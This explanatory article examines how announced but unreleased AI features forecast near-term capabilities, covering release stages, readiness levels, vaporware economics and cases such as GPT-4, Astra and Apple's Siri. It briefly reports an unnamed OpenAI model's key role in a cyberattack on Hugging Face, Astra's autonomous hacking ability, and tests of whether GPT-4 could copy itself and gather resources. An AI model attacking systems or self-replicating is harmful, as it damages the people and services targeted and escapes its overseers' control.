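# What announced but unreleased AI features reveal about near-term capabilities

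## The stages from plan to public release, and how to tell them apart

Announced but unreleased AI features are abilities, products and models that a company has shown, promised, tested or accidentally disclosed before the public can use them. Outsiders learn about them from product plans, demonstrations, published test scores, unused code in apps, trials with selected customers, and safety notices about models that only the developer can run. Investors, regulators and researchers study these sources for signs of what publicly available AI systems will be able to do in the next few months.

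An announcement's value as a forecast depends heavily on how much of the feature already exists. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, an OpenAI post from 18 August 2026, discussed both Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI staff were already testing, and the company's largest planned training run, which it had put on hold. OpenAI began releasing Astra sixteen days later, while the training run was still only planned.

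### How developers build a model, and a feature around it

A large language model produces text using its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the usual two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of internet text. Post-training then shapes how it answers. People write sample answers and rank the model's attempts from best to worst. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and its predictions serve as scores that the first model is trained to raise. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

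During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so a published test may concern a different copy from the one on sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a document covering the models' tests, abilities and risks, reports results from the final checkpoints unless it notes otherwise. But Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and it gave outside evaluators different versions, some trained against harmful answers and some not.

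GPT-4 got most of its raw ability from pretraining. OpenAI found that the model did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. But on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness built around common misconceptions, the pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI reported a large gap only after post-training. So in 2022 the company had a model that could pass exams well before it had one fit to answer the public. Reinforcement learning on written chains of reasoning has since become very important for capabilities, according to Buck in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research. The end of pretraining is therefore a weaker sign now that an ability is complete.

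Safety testing overlaps with all of these stages. OpenAI tested checkpoints of GPT-4 before training ended, hired more than 50 outside experts to attack the model, and used their findings to retrain it.

A product feature adds software to the model, such as an interface, connections to other programs, monitoring and billing. The software, the model or both may delay its release. OpenAI (2026) added "dots", agents that run continuously, to Astra's system card on 29 September, 26 days after it released the model. It built them on existing capabilities, so the new part was mostly the product around Astra. Voice conversation in ChatGPT also required a new text-to-speech model, which OpenAI combined with Whisper, a speech recogniser it had already published, and put into its phone app (*ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak*, 2023). Outsiders can forecast better if they know which part is missing,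 because building software around a model that already performs the task is fairly ordinary engineering, while nobody can schedule an ability that training has not yet produced.

### Six stages

| Stage | What exists | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap item | A stated intention, with no evidence yet that the thing works | Nobody |
| Demonstration | Something that produced the result on show at least once | Its maker |
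| Switched-off feature | Code inside a product, behind a feature flag (a setting that turns code on or off for some or all users) | Sometimes employees or testers |
| Internal-only model | A trained model | Its developer, and perhaps a few outside testers |
| Restricted release | A working model or product | Selected organisations or users |
| General release | A product on sale | Any ordinary customer where the company sells it |

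A roadmap item can come with numerical predictions. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from much smaller models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. The company fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is computing power, c is the loss that no amount of computing removes, and a and b are constants, and the prediction proved accurate. OpenAI did nearly as well with a programming test, HumanEval, using models with a thousandth of the computing power, though GPT-4 fell short of the prediction on the easiest group of problems. A developer may thus have decent grounds for expecting a certain level of skill from a model that does not yet exist, but only on measures it knows how to extrapolate. Other trends can reverse, as happened when GPT-4 improved on a task in which larger models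 had been doing worse.

Models do not always move down the table in order, and one model can occupy several rows at once. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to everyone, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and computer security, and gives vetted users Mythos 5.1 with some of those blocks relaxed. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a code-scanning product open to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, so these customers can benefit from the restricted version without direct access to it. Other models are never released. An unnamed OpenAI model played a key role in a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had since deactivated it.

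Outsiders can see the least about models in the internal-only row. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that research and deployment are hard to separate inside a company, and a model that outsiders would call experimental may already be in daily use, including to help develop its own successors. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), outsiders also cannot tell whether such models go through the assessments that precede a public launch.

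*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, instead sorts releases by access. Its categories are closed development, research release, restricted and hosted access, and open access, which means anyone can obtain the weights. ChatGPT is a general release in the table but counts as restricted under this scheme, because customers never receive the model itself.

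### Three measures of time, and the case of GPT-4

Announcement lag is the time from public announcement to general release. Holding time is the time from the first internal use of a working model to its general release. Capability lead is the number of months before a public model matches what an unreleased model could already do.

The lead and the holding time are easy to confuse, but they can differ in length. If the public version keeps the ability intact, the lead ends at release, unless a competitor's launch ends it sooner. If safeguards remove an ability from the public version, as with parts of Fable 5.1's biology and security skills, the lead can continue after general release.

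GPT-4 illustrates the measures because OpenAI later published most of the dates. *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023) gives the launch date, OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) gives the testing dates, and *GPT-4 with Vision*, a guide by the computer-vision company Roboflow, gives the date developers got access.

| Date | Text | Image input |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training and starts preparing a release | Training ends "in 2022" |
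| 14 March 2023 | ChatGPT Plus subscribers get access, with a usage cap; developers join a waitlist | OpenAI shows examples and starts work with one partner, Be My Eyes |
| March to early August 2023 | On sale | Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people test it |
| September 2023 | On sale | 16,000 testers request 25,000 descriptions a day |
| 25 September 2023 | On sale | OpenAI starts a two-week rollout to Plus and Enterprise customers |
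| 6 November 2023 | On sale | OpenAI announces access for developers |

For text, the announcement lag was zero for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, so a reader who followed only announcements would have had no warning. The holding time was about seven months. For image input, the lag was 195 days for subscribers and nearly eight months for developers. Its holding time was nearly nine months at minimum, and about thirteen if its training also ended in August.

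In text capability, OpenAI was probably ahead of its competitors for almost as long as it held GPT-4 before release. At launch, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, while the best outside language model scored 70.7% under similar conditions, so no competitor seems to have caught up before then.

These figures rest on the uncertain assumption that internal use of GPT-4 began when its training ended. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were using the model for support, sales, content moderation and programming, but didn't say when they started. The company spent about six of the seven months between the end of training and release on safety research, risk assessment and further training, which changed the model. Part of any holding time is therefore spent finishing the product.

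### Separating a plan from a finished capability

The simplest test is whether the model or feature already exists. If a company reports measurements of a particular model, it does. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that evaluations "over the past few days" had shown large advances in Astra's programming and security skills. A statement that a company is "working toward" something is not evidence that it exists yet.

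Once a feature is known to exist, the next question is whether it works on inputs its maker did not choose. In March 2023 OpenAI illustrated GPT-4's image input with a handful of pictures, including a joke about an old monitor cable plugged into a phone, and GPT-4 explained them well. Blind users then pointed their phones at their own surroundings, and one told Be My Eyes that the system had "very confidently" described an item that was not on the menu. Roboflow later tested six kinds of task and found that GPT-4 answered questions about pictures well but could not draw accurate boxes around objects. OpenAI's original examples were real, but they gave little idea of how often the system would fail. Exams are somewhat better evidence than chosen pictures because other people write them. OpenAI did no special training for GPT-4's exams, checked which questions had appeared in its training data,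 and reported the lower of the scores with and without those questions.

The developer was still grading its own model, so confirmation by outsiders counts separately. Outside tests can also have the checkpoint problem, because the version tested may not be the version released. OpenAI gave several early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and found it ineffective at doing so. But the testers could not fine-tune these versions, and they never had the final one, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. Their result was sound evidence about the early versions but weaker evidence about the product. Outsiders may be unable to test a restricted model at all. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators could not examine Claude Mythos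 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

The last stage is deciding whether the system is reliable and cheap enough to sell, which depends on the use. When OpenAI put image input on general release, it judged the system unfit for any medical function, and Be My Eyes warned its users against relying on it to read prescriptions or cross a street. Cost had already limited the text version. In March 2023, OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained" and rationed access. A single launch date for GPT-4 therefore doesn't show that it was ready to draft emails but not to read X-rays.

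### Readiness levels

Technology readiness levels, which NASA uses to grade how mature a spacecraft component is, are a formal version of these tests. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2021) adapts them to machine learning with a scale from 0 to 9. A project must pass a review at the end of each level, and the panel grows from the research lead alone at level 0 to representatives of every group with a stake at level 8.

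Levels 0 to 2 are research, which moves from first principles to small experiments and then to a proof that the method works in simulated conditions. At level 3 engineers write sturdier prototype code. Level 4 is a demonstration on real data from a possible application, and companies often pause projects after this level until they have people to spare. At level 5 the technology becomes a "capability", part of a larger real-world process, and passes from researchers to product teams. Many projects end at this handover, which managers call the valley of death. Levels 6 and 7 turn the code into a product and fit it into existing systems. At level 8 the technology works in its final form under expected conditions, and the organisation decides whether and when to deploy it. Level 9 is deployment, with constant monitoring. Any change to the deployed version sends the work back to level 7 or lower.

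A system's level on the scale is the lowest level among its parts, so a system with an excellent model and an unfinished data pipeline is still unfinished. High accuracy alone does not raise the level. Lavin and colleagues give a sample record for a tool that examines brain tissue. An announcement that reported only its accuracy, above 0.97 in classifying the five main brain cancer types, would make it sound like a finished product, but it is at level 4, partway up the scale. A different imaging source would require full retraining, and a human expert has to stay involved.

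The scale fits general-purpose models less well. It is designed for technology whose purpose a team can write down, and GPT-4 had thousands of uses, each at its own level. When it launched in March 2023, its text input was at about level 9 and its image input at around 5 to 7. Under the lowest-part rule, the whole model would be graded by its least finished ability, and ChatGPT subscribers would have learned very little from that grade. The scale is also meant for capabilities that developers specify before they build them, but OpenAI found out how strong Astra was at computer security by testing it.

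A gap near the top of the scale matters more for forecasting, because the decision at level 8 doesn't separate the reasons for not deploying. A model that fails one time in five and a model that is too good at breaking into computers could both stop there. Specialists in other fields have needed extra scales for similar reasons. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) summarises separate scales for manufacturing, commercialisation and human factors. AI companies seldom publish a readiness level in any case, so outsiders have to infer it.

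### Why companies hold back something finished

Misuse risk has become the most visible reason for delay, but its effect on timing is hard to judge from outside because the date depends on safeguards whose progress only the developer can see. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for computer security. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined that day to give a release date. Two days later, OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) and began the release, 27 days after the first disclosure. Selected organisations got access first, paying ChatGPT users were to follow "in the coming days", and the strongest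 security functions remained limited to a small group of testers. Anthropic took longer over Claude Fable 5, the general version of Mythos 5. When it launched the model in June 2026, the company said it had taken a few months to make the safeguards robust enough. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, is the best-known case of a company withholding finished work because of misuse risk. Misuse concerns therefore tend to split a release into a general version that arrives in weeks or months and particular abilities that stay restricted much longer. OpenAI restricted face recognition in GPT-4 in this way, training the launch version to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people in photographs.

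Delays over misuse concerns can last longer when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because it cannot recall them afterwards. OpenAI planned to release an open model in early summer 2025, then scheduled it for a particular week that summer, and then postponed it indefinitely to run more safety tests, The Hans India reported in *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

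The cost of computing usually delays wide use more than first use. Companies can sell an expensive model immediately at a high price or under a quota, then loosen the limits as they add hardware and make the model more efficient. This kind of delay is the easiest to forecast because costs tend to fall steadily. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, matched or beat June's Fable 5 on agentic programming tests at roughly half the cost per task. Safeguards, however, add to costs. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors.

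A feature that is still unreliable is not quite finished, even if the announcement implied otherwise. Progress can be quick when users can report the errors and engineers can fix them through training, as happened with reading printed text during the Be My Eyes trial. Rare, confident mistakes are harder to fix, and a release date that depends on removing them deserves little trust. Low-stakes uses will normally appear first.

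Companies may hold back a working product or release it suddenly for commercial reasons. Buck estimates the delay at about seven months for GPT-4 and ten for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, counting o1's from the earliest reports of the project. He thinks competition now prevents companies from waiting that long, though one with a secure lead could do so again. Companies may also delay for reasons other than profit. OpenAI gave worry about a race between developers as one reason for its six months of work on GPT-4, but it launched the model even though forecasters it had recruited predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that danger. When only strategy is holding back a finished product, a competitor's launch is probably the event to watch for.

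The timing of legal obstacles depends on governments. A feature may appear in one country and not another, or be withdrawn after release. Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's archived copy of the models' system card, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The engineering had not changed, and by 1 September Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 to the public.

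Several of these reasons usually apply at once, and a company can choose which to mention. During the same months, GPT-4's image input was error-prone, raised privacy questions about faces and needed scarce computing capacity. Solving only one of those problems would not have been enough to release it.

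## Why companies announce early, and how often announced products arrive on time

Companies announce products early because an announcement can change what people buy before the product is available. The US Justice Department accused IBM of exploiting this with its System/360 computers, which the company announced long before it could deliver them. In a 1983 book on the case, the economists Fisher, McGowan and Greenwood defended IBM, arguing that truthful announcements can only help competition and that a company caught lying would soon lose credibility and sales. Economists have since found exceptions to both claims.

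### How an announcement makes buyers wait

Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) showed that even a truthful announcement can do harm when a product becomes more useful as more people own compatible ones. If a new technology is incompatible with an established one, early adopters have few other users to share files or accessories with, so buyers may all stay with the old technology even if most would eventually gain from switching. An early announcement persuades some buyers to wait, which gives the new product customers at launch and slows the growth of the old one's user base.

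Fu-Chuan Lai's *Notes on "Installed Base and Compatibility"* (2009) set out a simple version of the model. One new customer arrives in each period. The old product gives each user a + bx per period when it has x users, the new one gives c + dx, and r is the interest rate. The new product goes on sale at time T, when the old one has T users. If all later customers are going to choose the new product, the first of them will do so only when

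c + d/r ≥ a + bT.

The left side is the value of joining a network that will keep growing, and the right side is the value of being the last person to join the old one. Now suppose the seller announces the product τ periods before launch and every new customer waits. At launch the condition becomes

c + dτ + d/r ≥ a + b(T − τ),

which is easier to meet. The announcement can rescue a product that would otherwise have failed, provided the customers don't lose too much by going without in the meantime. It can also leave people worse off overall, because existing users are stuck on a network that has stopped growing and some later customers would have preferred the old technology. The seller could win over the same buyers by cutting its price, but an announcement costs it nothing.

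Dranove and Gandal (2003) found evidence of this kind of waiting in the home video market. The announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, slowed the adoption of DVD.

Buyers may also wait when other people's choices don't matter to them. Suppose a business needs a piece of software for the next 24 months. A rival's product is available now and gives 10 units of value a month, or 240 in total. A better product gives 14 units a month but arrives in m months. If the prices are equal and the buyer cannot change products later, waiting pays when

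14 × (24 − m) > 240, which means m is below about 6.9.

A seller that expects to need nine months therefore gains by promising six. The buyer waits, expecting 252 units, but gets 210, which is 30 fewer than the rival's product would have given. The seller may still keep the sale when it admits the delay. At month six, the buyer can switch to the rival's product and get 180 units over the remaining 18 months, or wait three more months and get 210. The first six months are lost either way, so the buyer does better to keep waiting.

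### When false dates, honesty and silence pay

Farrell and Saloner assumed that announcements are true, but Levy (1996) dropped that assumption in *Vaporware*. The word "vaporware" commonly means any promised product that arrives very late or never, but Levy used it only for announcements that a company knows to be false. In Levy's model, a company will upgrade its product at one of three dates, and customers don't know which. They will pay extra for the current version just before the upgrade because they expect its network to win. A company with a late upgrade can collect this money sooner by claiming an earlier date, but only if customers believe the claim, so Levy describes a successful lie as cashing in on a reputation for honesty.

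A false announcement may instead be aimed at a competitor. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Bayus, Jain and Rao modelled companies that announce products to dissuade rivals from developing their own. A rival that anticipates strong competition expects less profit from entering the market. The model assumes that lying carries a penalty.

Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005), in *Vaporware*, worked out where such a penalty could come from. In their model a company launches two products in succession, each of high or low quality. The company knows θ, the chance that any product of its own turns out well, but customers do not. Before each launch it can announce the product's quality at no cost. If there were only one product, every company would claim high quality and customers would ignore the claim. When a second product is coming, a company whose first product is poor will admit it if

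δ × N₂ × [θπH + (1 − θ)πL] ≥ N₁ × πL.

Here N₁ is the number of extra customers who would wait for the first product because of a lie, and N₂ is the number of extra customers who would wait for the second because the company had been honest. πH and πL are the profits per waiting customer on good and poor products, and δ is the weight the company gives to future profits. A higher θ raises only the left side, because more innovative companies have more to lose from a bad reputation. Companies above some cutoff therefore tell the truth, and those below it always promise high quality.

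Suppose all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally common and the cutoff is 0.5. A promise of high quality then raises customers' estimate of the chance that the product is good from 50% to only 57%. After a poor first product, customers put the chance of a good second one at 67% if the company was honest and 22% if it lied. Choi and colleagues proved that customers still gain on average from such announcements, because they discount the promises and learn from the admissions. This result depends on the absence of network effects. In the version published in 2010, they also conclude that announcements can be partly informative even though making them costs nothing.

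A company may do best to stay quiet when announcing a product would show competitors that a market is worth entering. Ofek and Turut (2013), in *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, modelled an established company that has its own estimate of demand for a new product and faces a possible rival. If the company is bad at forecasting demand and gains little from customers waiting for its product, it does best to announce a plan whether or not it has one, because the rival learns little about the market from the announcement but still expects competition. A good forecaster that gains little from waiting customers keeps quiet about real plans, a strategy Ofek and Turut call suddenware. A good forecaster that gains a lot from them announces truthfully, even without any penalty for lying. Ofek and Turut's technical appendix (2012) adds that customers who wait for the established company's product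 also enlarge the rival's potential market, which encourages the rival to invest more.

Announcing early can also hurt a company with a popular product, because customers may stop buying the current version. Rao and Turut (2019), in *New Product Preannouncement*, note that an announced product can affect what people choose before it is available. *Vaporware: a tug of war between market freezing and cannibalisation* (2008) concludes that misleading announcements are profitable only for companies with a small market share and a large improvement to promise, although dominant companies such as IBM are the ones usually suspected of making them. The models disagree because they differ on the main effect of an announcement, so a company's size alone is a poor guide to its honesty.

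### How often announced products arrive late

Bayus, Jain and Rao also collected data on 123 key software products announced before their introduction between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% were more than three months late. The sample seems to include only products that eventually came out. If so, counting cancelled products would make the record worse.

That rate is high enough to change the decision in the 24-month example. Suppose a product promised in six months has a 47% chance of taking nine and otherwise arrives on time. The buyer can then expect about 232 units from waiting, so the rival's 240 is the better choice. Waiting makes sense only if the product has at least a 71% chance of arriving on time. The industry's record suggests a 53% chance, so a buyer who knew it would need a specific reason to trust this seller more.

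Missing a promised date can be expensive. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that missed product launch deadlines and found that announcing the delay reduced a company's market value by an average of 5.25%, or $119.3 million. Some of that drop probably reflects lost sales rather than lost trust.

Investors also distinguish between kinds of announcement. Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) examined software and hardware announcements using abnormal returns, the part of a share's return that wider market movements do not explain. Short-term abnormal returns were positive only for companies that gave specific information about the product. Long-term abnormal returns were positive if the company kept reporting on its progress. Both effects were stronger for more credible companies. *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre-announcement signals* (Prasad Mishra and Bhabra,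 2001) similarly found that share prices rose after announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, while investors ignored bluffs.

Investors' reactions to an announcement are a poor guide to how well the product will do. Michigan State University's *Stock market fails to predict product performance* (2017) describes a study of 208 vehicles that carmakers announced in the United States between 2001 and 2014. Short-term share-price reactions correctly predicted a vehicle's later performance only 48% to 55% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. The announcement's wording may be a better guide. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *How new product announcements affect share price and sales*, researchers counted innovation-related words in product announcements and found that fuller disclosure went with better later sales and share prices. But a company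 can describe a product in detail and still deliver it late.

### Telling a false date from an optimistic one

A delay does not show that a company lied. In October 1990, *PC Week* reported that Microsoft's operating system MS-DOS 5.0 might arrive as early as the first quarter of 1991, and Microsoft released it in June 1991. Either an invented date or an ordinary programming delay could explain the gap. US antitrust law allows for honest delays. As Levy explains, the Justice Department argued in a 1995 case against Microsoft that an announcement breaks the law only if it is "knowingly false" and also helps the company gain, keep or use market power.

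Honest optimism probably explains many missed dates, because software projects often run late even when there are no outside customers to mislead. In the Standish Group's 1995 survey of 8,000 US software projects, 16% finished on time, on budget and with all their planned features, and companies cancelled more than 30%.

Announced dates can also be too early on average even if every company is honest. Suppose nine companies each need nine months to finish the product in the 24-month example, and their estimates are 5, 6, 7 and so on up to 13 months. The average estimate is right. But a date wins customers only if it is less than 6.9 months away, so only the two most optimistic companies, with estimates of five and six months, announce.

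Whether a company is optimistic or deceptive affects how a forecaster should correct its announced release date. If the company is honestly optimistic, its past delays are a reasonable guide to the next one. A date chosen to hold off a competitor may have little connection with the engineering schedule, so adding the usual delay would not make it reliable. Internal schedules would be the best evidence of deception, but outsiders rarely see them before a lawsuit. A promise made just after a competitor's launch, with few details and no later progress reports, is more suspicious than a detailed one that the company regularly updates. Repeated delays hurt a company's credibility whatever their cause, because customers who have seen several missed dates have good reason to doubt the next one.

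### How far this applies to AI companies

The buyer's waiting problem is much weaker for AI subscriptions that customers can cancel each month. In the 24-month example, a monthly subscriber can use the rival's product until the better one arrives and then switch. The subscriber gets 312 units if the new product takes six months and 300 if it takes nine, compared with 240 for staying with the rival. The subscriber has no reason to go without a product while waiting, so a false date gains the seller little. An early announcement could still discourage a business from signing a two-year contract or rebuilding its software around a competitor's model. It could also affect sales of devices that people keep for years, so Apple's delayed Siri upgrade is closer to the classic case than a new chatbot feature is.

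Network effects also vary across AI products. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters gains little directly from other people using it. Developers benefit more from a popular model because others build compatible tools for it, so Farrell and Saloner's argument applies better to developers.

Frequent releases should make AI companies more honest, because customers soon get a chance to punish a broken promise. In the model of Choi and colleagues, all companies may tell the truth if future products matter enough. But the same model predicts that announcements about a company's last product carry no information. A developer that expects its next AI model to decide the competition may treat it as a last product and care less about its reputation. Vague promises weaken the penalty further, because it is harder to show that an assistant failed to become "more capable" than that a company missed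 a date.

OpenAI's seven months of silence before releasing GPT-4 resemble suddenware. Announcing the model in August 2022 would have shown competitors how well it worked while OpenAI had nothing to sell. But OpenAI was also still finishing the model, so the case only weakly supports the theory.

AI companies also address people who aren't deciding whether to buy anything. A roadmap item can help a company raise money or attract researchers who want to work on an ambitious project, even if the product is years away. Governments may respond to a claim about future capabilities with contracts and help in building data centres, or with new restrictions. OpenAI's early disclosure of Astra's hacking skills gave governments and security teams some warning, without giving customers a date to wait for. The models of buyers and rivals cannot show whether announcements to these other audiences are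 too optimistic. Investors have some protection if, as Prasad Mishra and Bhabra found, they reward evidence and ignore bluffs. Recruits choosing an employer, and officials planning for a model that only its developer can test, have much less evidence to check a promise against.

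## Demonstrations and dated promises compared with what shipped

Bayus, Jain and Rao found that almost half of the software products they studied reached customers more than three months late. AI features have a shorter track record, but the table shows what happened after seven of the best-known announcements of 2024 and 2025. Each lag runs from the announcement to the start of general release, which includes release to paying subscribers. Two of the products were still unreleased at the end of 2025, so their lags run to that date.

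| Feature or model | Announced | Promised date | General release | Lag in days | Did the release do what the company showed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's personalised Siri | 10 June 2024 | Within about a year | 14 September 2026, as a beta | 826 | Largely, on a rebuilt system |
| GPT-4o voice | 13 May 2024 | First tests "in the coming weeks" | 24 September 2024 | 134 | Mostly |
| GPT-4o live video | 13 May 2024 | None of its own | 12 December 2024 | 213 | Mostly |
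| GPT-4o image generation | 13 May 2024 | None | 25 March 2025 | 316 | Yes |
| OpenAI's Sora (video) | 15 February 2024 | None at first, then "this year" | 9 December 2024 | 298 | Partly: much shorter clips |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine | 29 March 2024 | None | None by the end of 2025 | More than 640 | No general release |
| Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth | 5 April 2025 | None | None by the end of 2025 | At least 270 | No general release |

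When they first showed their products, the companies gave release timeframes only for the Siri upgrade and GPT-4o's voice, and both came later than promised. OpenAI and Meta showed the other products without saying when the public could use them, so those products took a long time to arrive but weren't strictly late.

### Apple's personalised Siri

In June 2024 Apple (2024) announced Apple Intelligence, a collection of AI features for its phones, tablets and computers. The most ambitious were for its voice assistant, Siri, which would draw on a user's emails and messages, interpret what was on the screen, and carry out tasks in and across apps. If a user asked "When is Mom's flight landing?", Siri would find the flight details and check them against live tracking. Apple promised the first features for that autumn and said that "some features" would follow over the next year, without saying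 which.

On 7 March 2025 Apple admitted that the Siri features would take "longer than we thought" and said it expected to deliver them "in the coming year". Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) took this to mean the next yearly version of the iPhone's operating system, because Apple's product year begins at its developer conference each June. PYMNTS's *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Claims It Misled Investors* cites reports from February 2026 that some features planned for March would slip again, to May or September. The upgrade reached users 556 days after Apple's delay statement, later than Daring Fireball's reading implied.

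By then Apple had announced it a second time. On 8 June 2026, Apple (2026) introduced "Siri AI" with examples much like the old ones, such as finding a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Apple promised a public beta later that year, and *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27* (Holt, 2026) reported its release on 14 September, 98 days after the second announcement. Developers could run the new Siri on their own devices the day Apple announced it in 2026, which nobody outside the company could do in 2024.

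The released version seems to do roughly what Apple had described two years earlier. Christoffel (2026) concluded this in *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for* after a month with the beta, though one satisfied reviewer's experience doesn't show how often it makes mistakes. The new Siri worked only in English until Apple added more languages on 26 October, and at launch it was unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the European Union and on all Apple devices in China.

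In 2024 Apple presented its own models as the basis of the Siri upgrade, with ChatGPT as an optional extra. Michaels (2026) reported in *WWDC 2026* that the 2026 version instead blends Apple's models with Google's Gemini, and Apple says it rebuilt Siri "from the ground up". The 2024 announcement was therefore a fair guide to what phone assistants would eventually do, but a poor one to when Apple could deliver it.

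### The warning in Apple's press briefings

After the June 2024 announcement, Apple staff demonstrated some of the new features to small groups of journalists, but none of the personalised Siri features. This gave outsiders a useful clue from the first day about how real those features were. The technology writer John Gruber later set out a scale of how real an announced feature is. The lowest level is features the company will not demonstrate at all, followed by features its own staff will demonstrate to the press, features outsiders can try under supervision, unrestricted beta software, and finally products on sale.

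Gruber (2025) reported in *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino* that every Apple Intelligence feature released by March 2025 was one that Apple's staff could demonstrate in June 2024. When Apple launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024, it promoted the Siri features in the launch presentation and in a television commercial, but again did not demonstrate them to the press.

Gruber drew up the scale after learning about the delay, and it covers only one company's products. The features Apple did not demonstrate were also the hardest to build, so difficulty could explain both the lack of demonstrations and the delay. The scale is still useful to forecasters, because they can seldom judge from outside how hard a feature is to build but can easily see whether anyone has used it.

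Gruber had trusted Apple because it usually delivered what it announced. The exceptions, including AirPower, a charging mat announced in 2017 and cancelled 18 months later, were few and mostly minor. But that record came from products whose engineering Apple understood well, so it was much weaker evidence that Apple could deliver an assistant that had to read people's private messages and act on them correctly.

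In June 2024, Apple showed the public a video in which an Apple director asked Siri about a flight. iPhone in Canada's *Insiders Say Apple’s Siri AI Demo Was Fiction* (2025) relays claims that the software was so slow that Apple had to assemble the segment from several staged shots. No single shot ran from the request to the answer. Apple executives said in June 2025 that the software in the video was real but not reliable enough to release. Both accounts could be true, because a system can work well enough to film and still fail too often for daily use.

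### "Available now", and the lawsuits

Apple claimed more in its advertising than in its press release. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025) describes an inquiry by the division, an industry body whose rulings companies follow voluntarily. Apple's website had put "Available Now" above a list of features that buyers of the new iPhone 16 could not yet use, including an image generator, custom emoji and access to ChatGPT. Apple released these between October 2024 and March 2025. The division found that the claim was unsupported when Apple first made it, and that footnotes did not correct it clearly enough.

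This finding did not cover personalised Siri, which Apple had advertised under the same heading, because during the inquiry Apple told the division that Siri was behind schedule and permanently withdrew its "More Personal Siri" video. The features the division did criticise arrived within the period given in Apple's press release. Apple disagreed with the finding but agreed to follow the recommendations.

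Buyers also sued Apple. *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains how the plaintiffs valued the missing features. Their survey suggested that the Siri advertising had raised what people would pay for a phone by 5.5%. On an average price of about $1,110, that is roughly $61 a phone, or $2.26 billion for 37 million devices. Apple settled for $250 million, about 11% of that, without admitting wrongdoing. If every owner claimed an equal share, each would get less than $7 per device. Normally only some owners claim, which allows larger payments, and Revell (2026), in *Apple settlement could mean a payout for some iPhone owners*, put the maximum at $95. A judge approved the deal in July 2026, according to Miller (2026), in *Apple Siri settlement*.

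The case never reached trial, so no court decided whether the advertising was false. Apple had argued that it told customers the features would arrive over time, that people buy iPhones for many other reasons, and that delivering a feature removes the harm caused by its delay. Apple also stressed how few features were late, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to U.S. Class Action Lawsuit Over Delayed Siri Features* (2025).

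A separate lawsuit by shareholders, who accuse Apple of overstating Siri's abilities, bears more directly on whether the company was deceptive or merely optimistic. According to 9to5Mac, Apple replied that there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that the work would take longer than expected. In February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, and Kessler Topaz, a law firm for the shareholders, says both sides have finished their written arguments on that request. If the case goes ahead, Apple may have to disclose its internal schedules.

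### OpenAI's and Meta's early showings

OpenAI's 2024 demonstrations, since overtaken by other products, show that the wait for release can vary widely even when a company demonstrates a working system. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI staff held a live conversation on stage with GPT-4o, a model that could process speech directly instead of converting it to text first. They interrupted it, asked it for a more dramatic voice and showed it a handwritten equation through a phone's camera. Users began receiving the text version that day. OpenAI said that a first group of subscribers would get the new voice in the coming weeks, then postponed the test by a month to improve the model's refusals and prepare for millions of users.

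The test started on 30 July, and other paying subscribers began to get the voice in late September. The camera feature followed in December. The live demonstration was good evidence that the ability existed, and the product largely matched it, but the audience could not see that four to seven months of work remained.

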